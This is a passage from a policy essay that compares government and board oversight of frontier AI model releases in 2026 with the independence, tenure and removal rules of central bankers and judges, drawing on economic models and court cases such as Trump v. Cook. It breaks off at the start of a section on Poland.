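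The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's view that officials are choosing which companies may sell a powerful technology, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's list of these records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages that identify trusted partners. The only record listed on the framework's legal authority is a draft of the June order, written nine days before Trump signed it.

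The government's grounds for secrecy include national security, companies' confidential customer lists and the privacy of legal advice to the president. The case for hiding the list of partners is reasonable, because attackers could use the list to learn which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool. That argument does not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners.

The public has also lost a source of information. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

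### Proposals for public criteria

Officials could publish the rules without revealing how they test models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government did this for decades with export controls on encryption, announcing the key lengths that triggered a review but keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants a similar public list of the AI capabilities that trigger a review. She would also require written reasons for each decision, published rules on who gets early access, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and the results.

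She also proposes letting a developer release its model if the review period runs out. Otherwise officials could block a release by doing nothing. But if CAISI remains short of staff, a dangerous model could reach the public because the testers ran out of time. To address this, De Mooy would let officials extend a restriction if they name a legal power and state their reasons. That would work only if Congress gave them a suitable power, since stretching export law caused the trouble in June.

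Sexton, of the centrist think tank Third Way, prefers mandatory vetting, and models that fail could not be released to the public. He would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year. He also considers an alternative, private auditors licensed by the government, who might be better protected from political pressure but would depend on fees from the companies they audit. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

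### Does winning an election settle the matter?

Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which risks the public should bear. Many of the people a frontier model could harm can vote in elections but have no say in how its developer is run. Governments also know things about foreign hackers that companies do not. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

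The June decisions, however, were only weakly accountable to voters. Congress had never clearly granted the power that Lutnick used, and Trump had disclaimed any licensing scheme in his own order. The Constitution bars Trump from running again, so voters can punish only his party. They also cannot judge the framework, because they are not allowed to read it. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, while Trump was threatening companies that tried to slow down.

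Public officials do have to answer some questions that company insiders can avoid. Members of both parties questioned Kessler in an open hearing five weeks after the letter, while Anthropic's trustees have no comparable duty to the public. The democratic argument therefore supports giving officials this power under a statute, with rules that voters and courts can see, much more than it supports a private letter from a cabinet secretary.

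### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work shortly afterwards.

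The department argued that a private supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy. That serious argument would have justified cancelling the contract and buying from someone else, but the label also discouraged other defence contractors from using Anthropic's products. Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the litigation.

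It is harder to tell whether the June letter was part of the same quarrel. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models, even though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. But Amazon's report was real, and officials also held back the next model from OpenAI, a company they were on much better terms with. They lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which would be odd if they were trying to punish Anthropic. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

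A mixture of motives seems most likely, but nobody outside the government can confirm this without seeing the evidence and the criteria. Other companies can't tell either, and a cautious chief executive will assume that offending the administration is dangerous whether or not it is. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can delay a company's revenue could demand political concessions from it, including over its models' output.

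This danger would grow if officials could also approve or reject the people who run AI companies. No American official has that power now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An official with a general power to judge his fitness could have ended the standoff by declaring him unfit. Anthropic's customers regained access to the models after 19 days, but a dismissed chief executive would probably not have returned, and his successor would have known that he was dismissed after resisting the government.

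A power to reject leaders would therefore need narrower grounds, such as proven dishonesty or a serious criminal record, than a power to delay a model. The officials who use it should not also buy AI for the government, and the president should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Except in an emergency, a court should hear the leader's appeal before the rejection takes effect.

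## Central bankers: long terms, limited goals and protection from dismissal

A central bank issues a country's money and sets a short-term interest rate that affects what everyone else pays to borrow. Lower rates encourage spending and hiring, but if they stay too low for too long, prices rise faster. Until about 1990, finance ministers in many rich countries set this rate themselves or could overrule the central bank. Most of these countries then gave the job to unelected officials. New Zealand did so in 1989, Britain in 1997 and the euro countries in 1999, when they adopted a shared currency. These officials have much more job security than anyone in Washington who now decides on AI releases, and economists have spent decades studying its effects.

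### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Politicians facing an election want low interest rates, which is one good reason not to let them set those rates. Another reason applies even to a government with no selfish motives. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may be unable to keep a sensible promise because, when the time comes, breaking it is the better choice.

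*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, gives one of their examples. A government would prefer that nobody settled in an area exposed to storms, because protecting settlers costs more than the land is worth. It announces that it will not help them, but once people live there, building defences is the right thing to do. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and move in. If the government could bind itself to refuse, nobody would settle and it would pay nothing. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to taxes and financial regulation.

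Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the argument into a simple model of inflation in 1983. In the version that economists now usually teach, a policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level. The policymaker would like output to be k per cent above normal. The number λ measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on inflation in this way:

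y = π − πᵉ + ε

The term πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages, and ε is an unforeseen shock, such as a sudden rise in oil prices. Only unexpected inflation raises output. If prices rise faster than workers expected, their wages buy less, so companies hire more of them.

People form their expectations first, then the shock arrives, and then the policymaker chooses inflation, when expectations can no longer change. The policymaker's best choice satisfies π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ). Shocks average zero, so people's expectations are right on average only if πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk. Average inflation is therefore also λk, and the average output gap is zero.

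Suppose k is 2 and λ is 0.5. If people expected no inflation, the policymaker would create about 0.7% to raise output. People know this, so they don't expect zero. The policymaker has a reason to surprise them unless they expect 1%. The country then has 1% inflation every year and no extra output. A policymaker who could make a binding promise of zero inflation would do better, with the same average output and no inflation.

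Alan Blinder, who was vice chair of the US Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, objected that he and his colleagues never tried to push output above normal. In the model, their k was zero, so they had no temptation to resist. He was probably right about his colleagues, but elected politicians can have a large k, especially before an election, so the argument against letting them set interest rates still holds.

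### A stricter banker or a better contract

A government can reduce average inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Rogoff (1985) proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. With k still at 2, a banker whose λ is 0.1 produces average inflation of 0.2% instead of 1%.

The second, stricter banker does less to offset a shock. The output gap after a shock is ε/(1 + λ), so a shock of −3 leaves output 2% below normal under the first banker and 2.7% below under the second. The first banker lets inflation rise to 2% to save jobs, while the second allows only about 0.5%.

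Rogoff proved that the ideal banker cares a great deal about inflation but also cares about unemployment. The ideal banker is less strict about inflation when economic shocks are larger, because ignoring unemployment then does more harm. If society's own λ is 0.5, the model's ideal banker has a λ of about 0.08 when shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 0.26 when the standard deviation is 3 points.

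Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed how to avoid this trade-off. The government hires a banker with ordinary preferences and ties the banker's rewards to actual inflation. In the model above, the right penalty is λk per point of inflation. It removes the temptation that raises average inflation but leaves the banker just as willing to respond to a shock.

| Banker | Average inflation | Output gap after a shock of −3 | Inflation after that shock |
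|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 1% | −2% | 2% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.2% | −2.7% | 0.5% |
| λ = 0.5 with Walsh's contract | 0% | −2% | 1% |

In theory, then, a good contract works better than a careful choice of person, but somebody has to enforce it. The economist Bennett McCallum pointed out that the enforcer would be the same government that wanted the inflation, and it has little reason to punish a banker for producing it. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh judged that New Zealand had come closest to a performance contract, but that its system had not really been tested. New Zealand's governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose his job for missing it. Inflation rose above the agreed range of 0–2% in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

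Most countries settled for a public inflation target without a financial penalty. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson considered such targets imperfect but much easier to implement than contracts. Other research emphasizes job security more than the banker's character. *Central Banking as a Political Principal-Agent Problem* finds that close ties between central bankers and the politicians in office can do harm, particularly when an election is near. It concludes that personal independence from the government can solve this problem but appointing a strict banker cannot.

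### What protects a central banker

The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) answer the five questions about controllers in rather different ways.

| | Federal Reserve governors | ECB executive board |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | No expertise required | Recognised standing and experience in money or banking |
| Who chooses them | President nominates, Senate confirms | National leaders, after consulting the European Parliament and the ECB's governing council |
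| Term | 14 years, staggered | 8 years, not renewable |
| Who can remove them | President, for cause | EU Court of Justice, if the ECB's own governing bodies ask |
| Who questions them | Congress, at hearings twice a year | European Parliament, at hearings four times a year |

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors, and one term ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would fill only two seats in four years. But many governors leave early, so presidents usually fill more. The chair also serves a separate four-year term that a president can renew, so a chair who wants another term has a reason to please the president. ECB board members do not have this incentive, because they cannot be reappointed.

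American law also has a cooling-off rule, which Anthropic's trust lacks. For two years after leaving, a governor may not work for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System. Governors who serve their full term are exempt, which rewards them for staying.

A US president who controlled the Federal Reserve Board would still not fully control interest rates. The rate-setting committee has twelve votes, and five belong to the presidents of regional reserve banks, whom the White House does not appoint. The committee publishes how each member voted, so the public can see if a governor changes sides after a call from the president. The ECB leaves names out of its published account of discussions, partly to protect national governors from pressure at home. Publishing names can expose a captured official or make an honest one easier to attack, depending on who reads the record.

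Elected governments usually still set the goal. In Britain the finance minister sets an inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the bank will do, but there is no automatic penalty. American law is vaguer. It sets the goals of stable prices and maximum employment, and the Federal Reserve itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

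### Does independence work?

The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (later an OpenAI board member), which compared central bank independence and economic performance in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest for independence, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which scored lowest. Independence had no visible relation to unemployment, growth or how much growth varied from year to year, so the study did not find the drawback that Rogoff predicted.

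Sixteen countries is a small sample, and Germany had its own reasons to fear inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong lobby against inflation, above all in the financial industry, leads to both an independent central bank and low inflation. If he is right, another country that copied Germany's central bank law might see little reduction in inflation.

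A larger study, published in 1992 by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, gives his view some support. They scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. Argentina had replaced its governor almost once a year, regardless of the term set by law.

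But inflation can also cause turnover, since a government may dismiss a governor for failing to control it. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan tested this with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job. The link between turnover and inflation is therefore real, but part of it comes from inflation causing turnover, while reformers care about turnover causing inflation.

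Newer research mostly supports central bank independence, with conditions. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found in 2020 that stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had reported in 2008 that such reforms worked best in countries where the law restrained politicians to a moderate degree. Politicians under weak restraint ignored the reforms, while countries with strong restraint already had fairly good policy, which left less to improve. Carola Binder used analysts' reports rather than legal texts to identify governments that were pressuring their central banks. On average, about a tenth of the banks were under pressure, and inflation was higher in their countries.

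None of these studies could randomly assign independence to countries, but together they are decent evidence that protecting central bankers lowers inflation where politicians respect the protection.

### Nixon and Arthur Burns

Richard Nixon believed that he lost the 1960 election because of tight monetary policy. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, an economist and old adviser, chair of the Federal Reserve. In White House recordings from 1971 and 1972, Nixon urges Burns to expand the money supply before the 1972 election. Nixon's aides also planted a false story in the press that Burns was seeking a large pay rise while asking other Americans to accept restraint.

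The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from above 5% in October 1971 to about 3.3% in February 1972. President Nixon easily won re-election that November. Consumer prices rose by about 3% during 1972 and 12% during 1974.

Burns was only one cause of the inflation. An oil embargo raised fuel prices, and Nixon's wage and price controls delayed some of the inflation until after the election. Many economists at the time doubted that higher interest rates were a good cure. Thomas Drechsel has tried to isolate the effect of political pressure using records of meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade and has no lasting effect on output. His method relies heavily on the Nixon episode to identify pressure, so the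 exact figure warrants some caution.

President Nixon had no legal power to dismiss Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chair, for refusing to loosen monetary policy, but he never needed it because he had appointed a friend. Protection from dismissal lets officials resist pressure, but it only helps if the person appointed wants to resist.

### Turkey's dismissals

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors in less than two years. He removed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, after Çetinkaya declined to cut rates as fast as Erdoğan wanted, and Murat Uysal in November 2020. He dismissed Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its rate from 17% to 19%. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened.

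His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year, although prices were rising quickly. Official annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Few countries had inflation nearly this high, although the war in Ukraine had raised energy and food prices everywhere. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team, which raised the rate to 50% by March 2024.

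Each dismissal also instructed the next governor. Kavcıoğlu did not need an order from Erdoğan, since he could see what had happened to Ağbal.

European law makes it much harder to remove a central banker. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority suspended the head of the national central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a bribery investigation. He and the ECB challenged the suspension at the EU's Court of Justice. The court annulled it in 2019 because Latvia had not provided enough evidence of misconduct, but did not find him innocent. The government that wanted him out had to prove its case to a court it did not control.

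### What job security also protects

Officials with secure jobs can be wrong for a long time. In 2021 the Federal Reserve and several other central banks treated rising inflation as temporary and kept interest rates close to zero. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. No governor lost their job over it, and a month earlier the Senate had confirmed the chair, Jerome Powell, for a second term by 80 votes to 19. Forecasting after a pandemic was very hard, and a rule that punished honest mistakes would have made officials timid. Still, the main consequence for a central banker who misses the target badly is a damaged reputation.

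They can also be careless about their personal investments. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Robert Kaplan, head of the Dallas reserve bank, had made several stock trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Federal Reserve was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren of the Boston reserve bank had traded in property funds. Both soon left, and Rosengren cited his health. Richard Clarida, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, had moved between $1 million and $5 million into stock funds the day before Powell announced in February 2020 that the Federal Reserve was ready to act. Clarida resigned in January 2022, shortly before his term was due to end.

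The Federal Reserve's inspector general found no broken laws but criticised Kaplan and Rosengren for creating the appearance of a conflict of interest. The finding is less reassuring because the Fed's chair appoints the inspector general. In 2022 the Fed banned senior officials from buying individual shares and required them to give 45 days' notice of most other trades and hold their investments for at least a year. The notice period makes it hard for officials to profit from knowing next week's decision.

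The ban did not stop all trading in individual shares. Financial disclosures published in November 2025 listed such trades by Adriana Kugler, a governor who had resigned that August. But the rule made her breach easy to recognise, because nobody has to prove what an official knew or intended if the official may not own the shares at all. The same rule would suit trustees and safety committee members at AI companies well, since they know before the public does which models will be late and which have failed their tests.

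### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed the economist Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's board for a term that runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her of having committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Five days later President Trump declared her dismissed for cause. No president had fired a governor before. Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing*, notes that Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, that Cook denies the accusation, and that prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026.

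Cook sued, and a district judge let her stay in office while the case went on. The judge thought the law probably did not allow dismissal purely for something a governor had done before taking the post. An appeals court refused to intervene, and the government went to the Supreme Court.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The government had argued that courts could not review a president's decision that there was cause to dismiss a governor. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this would turn protection from dismissal into at-will employment. He wrote that cause requires a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Without that limit, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and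 governors would have that in mind when voting.

The majority decided the case on narrow grounds. Trump had not told Cook what evidence he had or given her a proper chance to answer it, and the law entitled her to both. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority left open whether the alleged fraud, if true, would justify dismissal. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought it would. Justice Samuel Alito objected that his colleagues had settled hard legal questions before any court had established the facts.

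A footnote allowed Trump to try again with a fairer procedure, and in October he did. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) describes a "committee of inquiry" that would question Cook at the White House on 5 November. The three members, who all owe their posts to Trump, are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who heads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary.

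Cook was in Europe on official business that day, and the White House moved the hearing to 14 December, the date given in Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). On 17 November her lawyer said she would not attend, calling the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the committee had warned it might hold her absence against her. She was still in office then, 15 months after Trump declared her dismissed.

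If Cook did lie to a lender, the public deserves to know, because the Federal Reserve supervises lenders. But for-cause protection is only as good as the body that finds the facts, and a committee appointed by the president, who wants the vacancy, cannot settle the question convincingly in either direction. Latvia, by contrast, had to persuade judges in Luxembourg that it had grounds to suspend its central bank governor.

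Removing Cook would achieve less for Trump than it would have in 2025, because Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026. Four of the seven governors are holdovers from Biden's presidency, so filling her seat would give Trump's choices a majority of the board. But the Senate will probably reject any nominee who seems too close to the White House, according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026). Irwin adds that Powell, who stayed on as a governor after his time as chair, may now feel freer to leave. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department investigated Powell over his testimony about a building renovation, but it dropped the investigation after a judge threw out its subpoenas.

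Even a president's own appointee can disappoint him. Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called Warsh a "sock puppet" of the administration. In June 2026 the rate-setting committee under Warsh voted 12–0 against the cut that Trump wanted. Kuttner (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*, took the vote as a declaration of independence. One unanimous vote is weak evidence of that, since a chair who knows he will lose may vote with the majority. But it does suggest that long-serving colleagues can constrain a new chair, whatever his intentions.

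### Why an AI regulator might not get the same protection

On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump in a second case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause in 2025. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the justices upheld Slaughter's dismissal and overturned a 1935 precedent. Presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, even where Congress has required a cause.

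The majority based the exception for the Federal Reserve mainly on history. Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and another in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. Early American leaders therefore evidently accepted that a president need not control such a bank. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for similar precedents from the founding era when it considers other officials.

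An AI regulator would have no eighteenth-century precedent. If Congress created one tomorrow and gave its head a 14-year term with removal only for cause, a president could probably still dismiss that person. The ruling concerns federal executive officers, so it does not prevent such protection for state regulators or the trustees of a private company. Congress could also require several officials, or an outside body, to agree before a release or a ban takes effect, which would spread the power even if each official remained easy to dismiss.

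Legal independence also needs political support. President Andrew Jackson could not control the second national bank, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter. He won re-election that year, and the bank later lost its national role.

### Paul Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* that a legislature should insulate an agency from politics only under certain conditions. The table applies the main conditions to setting interest rates and to approving the release of a frontier model.

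| Condition | Interest rates | Releasing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a goal and check whether the agency meets it | Yes, through monthly inflation figures | No agreed measure of acceptable danger |
| The public's preferences are settled | Largely; few people want high inflation | No; people disagree about how much risk faster progress is worth |
| Elected politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes | Probably |
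| The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly, after a delay | Blocking a release works, but tests for danger are unreliable |
| The agency need not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Mostly, though rates affect savers and borrowers differently | No; a release can affect jobs, security and military power |

Central banking and frontier AI are most alike in the difficulty of keeping promises. A company may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, then find good reasons to release it when the model is finished and a rival is about to release its own. Kydland and Prescott's argument is a reason to give the decision to someone who does not share the temptation. Rogoff's result implies that this person should be more cautious than the company, and perhaps than the public, but not so cautious that useful models are never released.

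The limited goal is the feature of central banks that fits frontier AI companies least well, and nearly every other feature depends on it. Governments can give a central banker a 14-year term because everybody can look up the inflation rate and see how the banker is doing. A frontier AI company has no equivalent number set by law, and the broad missions of OpenAI and Anthropic do not supply one. If ten years pass without a disaster, an outsider cannot tell whether the directors were careful or lucky. Walsh's contract would fail for the same reason, because nobody can base a trustee's pay on catastrophes that did not happen.

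Long terms are therefore harder to justify for AI overseers. A trustee with 14 secure years and no measurable goal could do the job badly for most of them without anyone being able to prove it. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, now serves one-year terms as an Anthropic trustee, which give him too little security. A single, non-renewable term of perhaps five or six years would let a trustee defy colleagues and management, while limiting how long a poor appointee stayed in office as the technology changed.

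Legislators could also delegate smaller questions that do have answers, such as whether a company ran the required tests before a release, whether its security would stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and whether it reported an incident within the deadline. Experts outside the agency could check the official's work, as they do with interest-rate decisions. On these questions, a protected official with a narrow mandate would meet most of Tucker's conditions. By his test, elected politicians should decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for faster progress.

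## Judges: appointment commissions, secure tenure and removal

Many judges have even more secure jobs than central bankers, although no figure like the inflation rate shows whether they are doing well. Other rules make up for this. Judges decide only the disputes people bring to them, they usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn most of their decisions. Democracies broadly agree on these rules but not on who should choose the judges.

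### Who draws up the list

In the United States, the president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them by a simple majority. Senators can reject the president's nominee but cannot put forward another. The Constitution sets no qualifications for judges, not even a law degree. The Senate can also decline to act. In 2016 its Republican leaders, without breaking any rule, refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, President Obama's choice for the Supreme Court, saying that voters should first elect a new president. In 2020, also within the rules, Senate Republicans confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before a presidential election.

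England and Wales used to leave most judicial appointments to the Lord Chancellor, a cabinet minister who also headed the judiciary. Garoupa and Ginsburg (2008) write in *Guarding the Guardians* that lawyers who did not share the establishment's views were unlikely to become judges. Since 2006, a 15-member Judicial Appointments Commission, chaired by someone from outside the legal profession, has advertised posts and assessed applicants. It recommends one person for each vacancy, on merit alone. The minister, or a senior judge for most lower posts, can reject that person or ask the commission to reconsider, but cannot choose someone else. Candidates need a legal qualification and usually five or seven years of experience.

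Germany's parliament elects the 16 judges of the Federal Constitutional Court, half in each house, by a two-thirds majority. Party leaders control the list and usually agree beforehand which party may fill each seat. Candidates must be at least 40 and qualified to serve as judges, and some seats go to judges from the highest federal courts. The two-thirds rule makes each party choose candidates its opponents can tolerate, but it also lets a minority block candidates. In July 2025 the lower house called off a vote on three candidates after conservative members turned against one of them, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. She withdrew, and parliament filled the seats in September. German judges stay on after their terms end until a successor arrives, so a deadlock does not leave the court short of members.

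According to *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004), trial judges in 39 American states must periodically face the voters. In 29 of those states opponents can run against them, and in the other ten voters only decide whether to keep the sitting judge. Where opponents can run, almost any lawyer who files in time can be a candidate, though in some states a party primary narrows the field. Governors have more influence than these rules suggest, because they fill seats that fall vacant between elections. *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) covered ten states and found that only in Washington had most judges first taken office through an election.

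### What each tenure rule is for

| Judge | Term | Retirement age | Who can remove the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Life | None | House of Representatives impeaches, two-thirds of the Senate convicts |
| Senior courts of England and Wales | Until retirement | 75 | Monarch, if both houses of Parliament ask |
| German Constitutional Court | 12 years, not renewable | 68 | Federal president, if two-thirds of the court's judges agree |
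| Pennsylvania trial courts | 10 years, renewable by a yes-or-no vote | 75 | Voters, or a state disciplinary court |

Judges with life tenure need nothing further from the people who appointed them. But life tenure also makes vacancies unpredictable and encourages justices to time their retirement so that a president they like can name their successor. Germany's single 12-year term, like the ECB's single terms, gives much of the same freedom and produces vacancies on a predictable schedule. Someone serving a single term can still hope for a good job afterwards. Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management may have raised that hope among the other trustees.

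A fixed retirement age avoids having to decide whether a particular judge's mind is failing, but it works only if nobody can change the age for sitting judges or exempt favourites.

The American Constitution bars Congress from cutting a federal judge's pay, though Congress may raise it. Alexander Hamilton gave the reason in 1788: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

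Special removal procedures make dismissal slow and public, and they require people with different interests to agree. They can also make dismissal almost impossible. Parliament has removed a senior judge under its power to do so only once, in 1830, when an Irish judge had taken money paid into his court. Congress has never removed a Supreme Court justice.

Recusal, or withdrawal from a case, is for a judge who is otherwise fit for the job but has an interest in one dispute. Because it is much milder than dismissal, a legal system can require it for the mere appearance of bias. Somebody has to decide whether that appearance is strong enough, and another judge has to be available.

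### Judges who need the voters' approval

Elections should be less likely to affect sentences in Pennsylvania than in most places, because its trial judges serve for ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent, which they nearly always win. Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery there in the 1990s, accounting for the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and lasting differences between judges. The judges came up for election in different years, which helped the researchers separate the effect of an approaching vote from statewide changes in sentencing.

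Judges about to face the voters gave longer sentences than judges at the start of a term. The difference was 24–37% of the median sentence, which was about a year. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect. They argue that voters hear about criminals who reoffend after a short sentence but rarely about sentences that were too long, so judges who want to keep their jobs have more to fear from being lenient than from being harsh.

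Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where opponents can run and terms last four years. Their main sample covered 18,447 serious cases between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's election cycle than at the beginning, and sentences above the official guidelines became 50% more common. Sentences did not follow Washington's election cycle for judges about to retire, for less serious crimes, or in neighbouring Oregon, where politics should not produce the pattern. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to a change in the kinds of cases that reached the courts.

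The finding does not hold in every state. Dippel and Poyker found clear cycles in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, which earlier researchers had already studied, but in none of their seven other states. The best predictor of a cycle was whether sitting judges faced challengers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because challengers were about as common in Kentucky and Tennessee, which showed no clear cycle. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also dispute the direction of the effect. Using Pennsylvania data, they found that judges with a reputation for harshness became more lenient before an election, while lenient judges became harsher. On either account, a defendant's sentence depended partly on when the judge next faced election.

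AI company overseers who need reappointment would face a similar imbalance of information. Investors can immediately see what a delayed release costs them, but nobody can see a disaster that the delay prevented. If investors decided on reappointment, an overseer would have reason to approve more releases as the decision approached. Anthropic's trustees face less of this pressure because their fellow trustees decide, though they do so every year.

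### Do commissions and formal protections work?

Many countries have tried to limit politicians' influence over judges by setting up a judicial council, which helps to choose judges and often disciplines and promotes them. Garoupa and Ginsburg estimate that more than 60% of countries had one by 2008, up from 10% thirty years earlier. Using data on 121 countries, they compared each council's powers and its proportion of judges with four measures of the independence and quality of the courts. Once they allowed for national income and legal tradition, neither feature had a statistically significant link with any of the four measures.

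Their data also show that the rule of law got worse in 39 of the countries that had adopted a council since 1996 and better in 27. This is weak evidence that councils do harm, because a country may create one when its courts are already in trouble. The regressions also covered too few countries to rule out a modest benefit. But the regressions undermine the advice, common among international organisations, that every country should have a council with a majority of judges.

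Garoupa and Ginsburg point out that judges tend to dominate a judicial council even when they are a minority, partly because the other members rely on the courts for information, much as a company's outside directors rely on its management.

Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared judges' legal protections with how independent the judges were in practice. Only the rules on selection and removal made a difference, and they worked in combination. A careful appointment process does little if the government can dismiss whoever is chosen, and secure tenure doesn't help much if the government has appointed its friends, as Nixon did with Burns. The effect was strongest in authoritarian countries and in places where other institutions already limited the executive. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, however, lists several studies that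 found a weak link between written protections and actual independence, and some that found a slightly negative one.

### Poland: a new way to choose the people who choose judges

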